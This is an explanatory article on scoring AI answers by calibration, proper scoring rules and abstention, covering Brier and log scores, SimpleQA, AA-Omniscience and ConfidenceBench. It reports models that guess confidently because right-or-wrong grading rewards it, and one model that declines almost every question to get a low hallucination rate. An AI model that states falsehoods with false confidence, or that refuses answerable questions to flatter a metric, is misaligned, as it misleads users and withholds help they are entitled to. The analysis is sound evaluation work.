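# Scoring AI Answers by Calibrated Confidence and by Informative Closeness to the Correct Answer

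## Calibration, accuracy and informativeness: what each one measures

Researchers usually score AI systems on factual questions by counting right answers. This doesn't measure how well a system's confidence predicts whether it is right, or how much an answer tells the reader, which can be a lot even when the answer is slightly wrong. Meteorologists and statisticians developed most of the tools for judging confidence, because weather forecasters give probabilities of rain. Since the early 1960s, philosophers have studied how one false claim can be closer to the truth than another.

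A date of birth is enough to show the problem. Albert Einstein's is 14 March 1879, and a system that has to supply it might reply in any of these ways:

- "14 March 1879"
- "2 May 1879"
- "1879"
- "In the nineteenth century"
- "I don't know"
- "2 May 1879, but I'm only 40% sure"

Everyone ranks the exact day first, but people disagree about the other answers because some judge how far they can trust the reply and others judge how close it is to the correct date. A marker who cares only about truth ranks "1879" and "in the nineteenth century" equal to the exact day. Someone sketching a timeline of physics would prefer "2 May 1879" to "in the nineteenth century", even though the day is wrong. An engraver about to cut the date into a plaque is better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong day stated confidently, and an answer given with 40% confidence at least warns the engraver to look it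 up.

### Confidence and how often it turns out right

Stated confidence is the probability, given as a number or in words, that a system assigns to its answer being right. Calibration is how closely that probability matches the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated system gives answers at 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Nobody can check calibration from a single answer. The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, gives the same warning about single forecasts. A perfectly calibrated system could easily give the wrong day at 40% confidence, since about six in ten of its answers at that confidence are wrong.

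Calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. The tester sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin k, which holds nₖ answers, the tester takes the average stated confidence cₖ and the share of right answers aₖ, then averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Suppose a system answers 200 questions, 100 of them at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and gets 60 right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the 90% group and zero in the 60% group, so the calibration error, which is the average of the two, is 0.15.

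Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time when it states 70% confidence, and right 70% of the time when it states 90%. If a single bin covers both groups, with equal numbers of answers in each, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 80%, so the bin shows no error. With one bin for all answers, calibration only compares the average forecast with the average outcome, according to the WMO guide.

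Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which is 60% in the example. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. The system in the example has no discrimination, because the answers it gives with 90% confidence are no more likely to be right than those it gives with 60% confidence. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC (relative operating characteristic) curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

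A forecaster can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. When the stated probability was under 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, but the high probabilities overstated the chance of rain. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

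### Scores under which honesty pays

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, had a practical worry. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would mark them could find it easier to study the marking scheme than the weather, and would then forecast something other than what they expected. He wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to. In its common modern form, the Brier score for one forecast is

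(q − y)²

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The tester averages this over all forecasts, and lower is better. For an AI system's answer, the "event" is that the answer is right. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

Now take a forecaster who believes that the probability is p and considers reporting q. The score she expects is

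p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. So she gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a score as proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief, and as strictly proper if doing so always makes it worse. The Brier score is strictly proper.

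The absolute gap |q − y| fails this test, although it resembles the squared gap. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise to prove that the best report under the absolute gap is always 0 or 1. For someone with a belief of 70%, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Scoring by the absolute gap would therefore train forecasters, or AI systems, to exaggerate their certainty.

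As a scoring rule for forecasts, plain accuracy gives one point when the outcome the forecaster thought most likely happens. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster loses nothing by being honest under it, but she has no incentive to report her exact confidence, because 51% and 99% earn the same point.

The other widely used strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. It differs from the Brier score mostly in how it penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster who states 90% and is wrong receives a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms. At 99%, the Brier penalty rises to 0.98 while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 4.61. At 100%, the Brier penalty reaches its maximum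 of 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so one false certainty makes the forecaster's average infinite too. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a false certainty would harm the people relying on the forecast. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and its counterpart Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

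### The forecaster who always states the average

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days on which she says 30%. But her forecast can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to argue that calibration is only a minimal requirement. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) gives a variant in which the forecaster always says 50%, and credits the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg with the idea that calibrated forecasters need a further comparison, which they called refinement.

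The Brier score catches the difference, and a formula from the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 shows where. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that every forecast in group k has the same value cₖ. Write aₖ for the share of days in the group on which it rained and a for the share over all days. Then

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is the calibration term (forecasters call it reliability), and it is zero when calibration is perfect. The sum after the minus sign is resolution, which measures how far the outcomes in each group differ from the overall average. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The remaining term, a(1 − a), is the uncertainty in the weather itself, which no forecaster can change.

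Suppose three forecasters each give a probability of rain for the same 200 days, and it rains on 60 of them. The constant forecaster says 30% every day. The sharp forecaster says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are rainy. The timid forecaster sorts the days the same way but says 70% instead of 90% and 30% instead of 10%. Accuracy here is the share of days each forecaster would get right if a probability above 50% counted as "rain" and any other as "no rain".

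| Forecaster | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sharp | 90% | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Timid | 90% | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The uncertainty term is 0.21 for all three forecasters. Calibration error is the same for the constant and sharp forecasters, while accuracy and ROC area are the same for the sharp and timid ones. Only the Brier score differs across all three. It is also much lower, and so better, for the poorly calibrated timid forecaster than for the perfectly calibrated constant one. A low Brier score is therefore not proof of good calibration, though people sometimes read it that way.

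Brier's own example is similar. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better, while the forecaster's actual forecasts scored 0.19.

The timid forecaster should rank above the constant one because her forecasts can be corrected. Anyone who notices the pattern can read her "70%" as 90% and her "30%" as 10%, and then has the sharp forecaster's forecasts. The constant forecaster can't be corrected this way, because her forecast is the same every day. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this idea to calculate the calibration and resolution terms. Correcting the timid forecasts lowers her score from 0.13 to 0.09, and the difference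 of 0.04 is her calibration term. The corrected score is 0.12 lower than the constant forecast's 0.21, and that difference is her resolution.

The town's share of rainy days does not depend on the forecaster, but when an AI system rates its own answers, the share of right answers is the system's own accuracy. The system can therefore affect a(1 − a), which is 0.09 if it is right nine times in ten, 0.25 if it is right half the time, and 0.09 again if it is right one time in ten. A system that is right one time in ten and always states 10% confidence gets the same Brier score as one that is right nine times in ten and always states 90%. Even for weather, the WMO guide cautions that rare events make a good Brier score easy to get without skill, and Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two AI systems that answer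 the same questions differently are, in this sense, forecasting different events.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecaster who always gives the same forecast is harder to spot when the forecast is a whole spread of possible values, such as for tomorrow's temperature. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ, the current "state of the atmosphere", from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1. It then drew the outcome from a second bell curve, centred on μ, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw μ and forecast that second curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always forecast the long-run spread of outcomes, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2.

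A standard check for calibration measures what fraction of the forecast's probability lay below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are right, these fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many rounds. They did so for the ideal and climatological forecasters, and they spread nearly evenly for two others whose forecasts had built-in distortions. One of these two, based on an earlier example by Thomas Hamill, assigned each round at random to one of three biased students.

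The ideal and climatological forecasters differ in the width of their forecasts. The range that holds the middle 90% of the ideal forecaster's curve is about 3.3 units wide, against about 4.7 for the climatological forecaster's. Gneiting and colleagues call the concentration of a forecast its sharpness. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Their principle is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the narrowest forecasts among those that statistically match the outcomes.

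Sharpness is not useful without calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) points out that a forecast that puts all its probability on one value is perfectly sharp but may be nowhere near the outcome. The paper also shows that minimising a proper score is equivalent to maximising sharpness when forecasts are calibrated in a fairly strong sense, meaning that outcomes follow the stated distribution each time the forecaster states it. The Brier score shows why this holds for yes-or-no events. A calibrated forecaster's score is the average of cₖ(1 − cₖ), where cₖ is her stated probability, which falls as her probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

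Taken literally, the principle's "subject to calibration" condition excludes the timid forecaster but allows the constant one, even though the timid forecaster has a much better Brier score. The Brier ranking seems more sensible for anyone who can correct a forecaster's probabilities before using them. Someone who has to use the probabilities as stated may reasonably insist on calibration first.

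### Informative answers and close ones

Calibration does not penalize vague answers. A rain forecaster has to answer a fixed question, but a system asked for a date can reply "in the nineteenth century", which effectively answers an easier question. If the system is 99% confident and correct, its Brier score is 0.0001 whether it gives the century or the exact day.

Informativeness is how far an answer narrows down the possibilities, which depends on what the reader already knows. It can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. A reader who knows only that Einstein was born in the nineteenth century has 36,524 possible dates to choose from. The exact date removes all the uncertainty, about 15.2 bits. "1879" leaves 365 dates, so it removes about 6.6 bits. "In the nineteenth century" removes nothing for this reader, and neither does "I don't know", but the century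 would rule out many dates for a child who had never heard of Einstein.

A more informative answer is less likely to be right, because it rules out more possibilities and so has more ways of being false. The philosopher Karl Popper stressed this point about scientific theories. A system that earns points only for true answers therefore has a reason to be vague. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* contains an extreme case. It lets forecasters answer with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and a forecaster who always names the set of all possible distributions counts as calibrated under its definition, even though this rules out nothing. The WMO guide gives the everyday example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is of high quality but has hardly any value.

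Closeness is how near an answer is to the correct one, even if the answer is partly or wholly wrong. It differs from informativeness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "At least zero" is true but uninformative, and "nine" is false but close. "Ten" and "ten billion" are both false and about equally informative, since each gives a single number, but "ten billion" is much further from the truth, so a measure of information alone can't separate them. Truth alone doesn't determine closeness either, because "the number is either less than or greater than nine" is true but arguably less close to the whole truth than its negation, "nine", which is false.

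Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score gives credit for probability placed near the correct answer. Suppose a person was born in 1879 and two systems each give that year 40%. One puts the remaining 60% on 1880, and the other puts it on 1780. Their scores are identical under both rules. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the correct year, and the Brier score also depends on the sizes of the other probabilities, but not on how far those years are from the correct one. Some statisticians have defended this. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's 1979 view that, in judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability close around the true value should count. They call the matter open to debate and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the other way and proposed scores that are sensitive to distance.

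A weather model may correctly predict isolated thunderstorms in a region but get their exact locations wrong. According to the WMO guide, such a forecast is poor by most standard measures but could be very valuable to someone drafting a public warning. Dates are similar in that there is an obvious distance between a wrong date and the right one. Many subjects have no such obvious distance, and philosophers still disagree about how to define closeness for them.

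A true answer can leave a reader further from the correct date than a false one. If the correct date is 14 March 1879, a reader who believes the false answer "2 May 1879" is off by 49 days. A reader who is told "1879", which is true, and guesses the middle of the year is off by 110 days.

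## Tests that let a model decline to answer

Some tests accept "I don't know" and treat it differently from a wrong answer. Unlike tests that ask for a numerical probability, they record only whether the model chose to answer and whether the answer was right. The error penalty, the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a right one earns one point, determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Most tests of AI systems have no error penalty.

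### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

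Part of the paper's explanation concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could still teach it to say "I don't know" in such cases, but they argue that this mostly hasn't happened because of how researchers score the tests.

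An ordinary test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday guessed at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher, so a developer who tunes models to do well on such tests will end up with something like it.

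"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may still score below a "fair" reply that contains a hallucination.

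This makes a good case that the incentive exists. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from the incentive, because the paper has no experiment comparing the same model trained under two marking schemes.

### The confidence above which answering pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)k points from answering, which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues work in the other direction. They choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

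p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

= (p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t) / (1 − t)

= (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. The table gives the expected score for three thresholds and three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
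|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer under the first two penalties and decline under the third. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

A single threshold shows little about a model's confidence, since a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer at t = 0.75 and earn the same point if they are right. Repeating the question at several thresholds gives a narrower estimate without requiring the model to state a probability. If a model answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, it is acting as though its confidence were between 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioral calibration for a model whose choices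 to answer or decline match its chances of being right, and they suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

### The proposal to change existing benchmarks

The entrance exams for India's engineering colleges already penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add the recommendation that each question's instructions state the threshold and the penalty, as those exams do. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that often declines and one that rarely does can both be following the instructions sensibly, and which scores higher depends on the unstated penalty. If the test states the penalty, a single model can score best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that harm varies so much between uses and users that Kalai and colleagues settle for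 explicit, somewhat arbitrary thresholds.

They also want these penalties in the benchmarks developers already compete on. A new hallucination test does little if guessing raises all the other scores a developer publishes. They cite the 2025 AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain traction.

It is less clear how far this would change behaviour outside a test. People rarely tell a chatbot how much a wrong answer would harm them, and a model that declines correctly when the instructions state a threshold might still guess when they don't.

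### Earlier tests: TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and each reply is scored separately for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a system that always declined would get full marks for truth and none for informativeness. Its share of replies that are both true and informative would be zero.

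OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has short factual questions with one right answer each, and a grader marks replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its summary score, called the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions attempted. With N questions, c right answers and i wrong ones, it works out as

F = 2c / (N + c + i)

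One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, so a guess raises F on average if its chance of being right is more than half of F. For a model with an F-score of 0.40, that means any guess more than 20% likely to be right. The threshold is even lower for a weaker model.

The SimpleQA paper also suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, and the benchmark AA-Omniscience adopted that idea. AA-Omniscience has since taken over much of the older tests' role. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes it among the nine evaluations behind the company's overall ranking of AI models, but does not include TruthfulQA or SimpleQA.

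### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous questions and tried the rest on models from several developers to make sure they were hard. Models answer from memory, without web search. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how many points they lose for one, so the test has the error penalty that Kalai and colleagues wanted without the stated threshold.

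Another language model, from Google's Gemini family, sorts the replies into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted replies, and N for their total. The three main measures are

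accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / N

The index runs from −100 to 100. Its error penalty is 1, so answering pays above 50% confidence. Its denominator includes every question, while the denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out the ones the model got right. A hallucination rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. It means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, and declined or gave a partial answer the other half. The three measures fit together as

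index = 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy))

Partial answers score zero in the index, as declining does, and don't count as hallucinations. The grader's instructions are inconsistent, though, about which answers are partial and which are incorrect. They define a partial answer as accurate but at the wrong level of detail, yet one example marks "1.5" as incorrect when the correct version of a software library is 1.5.0. Another example accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres, although the instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure.

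### The first results

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis concluded that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. That conclusion applies to these questions, which the company had selected for difficulty, and not to questions in general.

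Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, which puts it close to zero on the index, while GPT-5's was 81%, which puts it at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but came first on the index because its hallucination rate was only 48%. Ranking by accuracy alone would have put both other models ahead of it.

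The models' ranking also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering, and mathematics. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

### Low hallucination rates from declining

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining mainly the questions it would get wrong, or by declining almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, does the latter. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in May 2026, it declined the vast majority of questions and scored −1 on the index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the results page for the original questions, later listed its hallucination rate as 1%, the lowest of any model. Together, the two figures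 imply that it answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly.

The table sets it beside other models on the original 6,000 questions. Values marked "about" follow from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | about 82% | −53 |
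| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 22% | −12 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | under 1% | 1% | −1 |
| A model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B know about the same number of answers, but they score 47 points apart on the index because Qwen rarely declines, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers. The index's ranking of the two MiniCPM models is harder to defend. The larger one, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, so it knows at least eight times as much as the smaller one. It still scores 11 points lower because it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

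In its note on MiniCPM5-1B, Artificial Analysis called abstaining the "more honest posture". It is better than what similar-sized models do, which is to attempt most questions and get nearly all of them wrong, leaving them with scores between −70 and −89. But someone who asked MiniCPM5-1B these questions would learn almost nothing.

Jackson and colleagues had already pointed out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36, although no model they tested did this, and even the most reluctant one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggested that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answers everything and gets half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always declines would still score 0. The confidence needed to justify answering would fall from 50% to 33%.

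The problem matters less at the top of the ranking now that models have improved. Before Artificial Analysis revised the test, it listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second at 43. A model that declined every question would have been far behind them, though it would still rank first among small models.

### Version 1.1 and the latest scores

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer separated the models and renamed the index "net score". Most models scored lower as a result, which the company attributes to the change in questions. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed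 by Carbon with 11%.

These figures work out to about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions for Carbon, and 68 right and 22 wrong for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Someone who can quickly check each answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon would probably be preferable otherwise.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead of the net score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the total, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%. The combination also gives little reward for learning. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined. Its net score rises from 40 to 50. But its hallucination rate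 also rises, from 50% to 67%, because it still makes 20 errors while the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 40 to 30. Its contribution to the overall ranking rises only from 8.5 points to 8.7.

This is still a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a widely followed ranking now takes some account of errors. Guessing can still raise a model's score elsewhere in the ranking. HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions that counts for 10% of the total, gives credit only for right answers.

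### More knowledge or better awareness of its limits

A model can score higher on these tests by learning more facts or by getting better at recognising which facts it doesn't know. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), by Yona and colleagues, argues that gains in factuality have come mostly from more knowledge rather than better awareness of its limits.

The AA-Omniscience results for two Anthropic models fit this claim. Both sets of figures are for the original questions, and all except the accuracy figures can be calculated from the published scores.

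| Per 100 questions | Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 67 |
| Wrong | 31 | 24 |
| Declined or partial | 33 | 9 |

The index rose by 38 points, 31 of them from additional right answers. Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors in total than the older model, but it is less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 70%, up from 48%. Some of that rise may come from the smaller number of failures, as in the example above, and the remaining questions may be ones where a model's errors are especially hard for it to detect.

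Google's newest models suggest the opposite. Excluding partial answers, about 93% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gives are right. If it declined questions at random, it would know about 93% of all the answers, but no model on the list has an accuracy above 68%. So it must be declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. When a smaller share of a model's answers are right, the hallucination rate can't show whether the model recognizes what it doesn't know or is just reluctant to answer. To find out, a tester would have to make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.

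### Near misses and wild errors

These tests deduct the same amount for every wrong answer. When the question is the heating value of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8. Under the grader's rules, "24.9" and "248" are both wrong, and each loses a point. "25" loses nothing because it counts as partially correct, although it is further from 24.8 than "24.9" is.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their scheme. They call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but argue that it is better than a right-or-wrong division because it allows a model to decline. They also suggest that a model should give the most useful reply it is confident enough in, which could be a less detailed one.

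Kalai and colleagues contrast a confident "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer would have been true of Kalai's birthday, but under AA-Omniscience's index it would earn at most a partial grade, which scores 0 points, the same as "I don't know". A date one day off would lose a point, as would DeepSeek's answer of 1 January.

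## Tests that ask a model for the probability that it is right

A test that lets a model decline gives only a rough idea of how sure the model is. To learn more, a tester can ask for a probability with every answer and then compare the probabilities with which answers were right. A model that doesn't know the answer can still give its best guess with a low probability.

### ConfidenceBench

Using this method, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 questions with four options each, 50 from each of these categories:

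- Spatial reasoning: where is a marble after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down onto a table?
- High-precision mathematics: take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to the nearest integer. (The answer is 85, but anyone who rounds √867 to 29.445 before reading off the digit gets 107.)
- Word lookup: which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of the second Harry Potter novel?
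- Unknowable: what colour was the kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

The first author wrote all the questions by hand. The team keeps them private so they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

The prompt calls for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the whole set three times. One human volunteer answered it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

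The table shows the models with the four best and five worst Brier scores, along with a random guesser for comparison. The last column is the score each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
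| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Random guesser stating 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

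Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family and generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, but the difference between standard and high effort was well within the variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, although it was one of the newest models. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether it was right.

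The comparison with the human is weak evidence either way. Two models scored 0.002 better than the volunteer, which is less than their scores varied between runs, and one person in one sitting can't represent people in general. The volunteer's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. They were 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on the unknowable questions, which averages 66%, not the reported 70.5%.

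On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated about a 25% chance of being right but were right much more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues regard this underconfidence as safer than overconfidence. The models' accuracy also suggests that some of the questions weren't unknowable, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others.

### A guesser and an overconfident expert

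ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, and on that basis call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model. Two imaginary test-takers show how far apart the two can be.

The first guesses at random among four options and always states 25%. She is right a quarter of the time, so her calibration is perfect. Her average Brier score is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

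The second is an expert who is right 90% of the time but always states 99%. Her calibration error is 9 percentage points, and her average score is

0.9 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.99 − 0)² = 0.0981

The badly calibrated expert gets a much better score. Only 0.0081 of it, the square of the 9-point gap, comes from miscalibration. She would have scored the other 0.09 even if she had stated 90% every time. The guesser is perfectly calibrated, so her whole score comes from not knowing the answers.

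The expert's score would worsen only slightly if she exaggerated even more. Anyone who always claims 100% gets a Brier score equal to their error rate, which for the expert is 0.10. Anyone who is right more than 81.25% of the time can therefore beat the calibrated guesser without indicating which answers to doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would have scored 0.173 by always claiming 100%.

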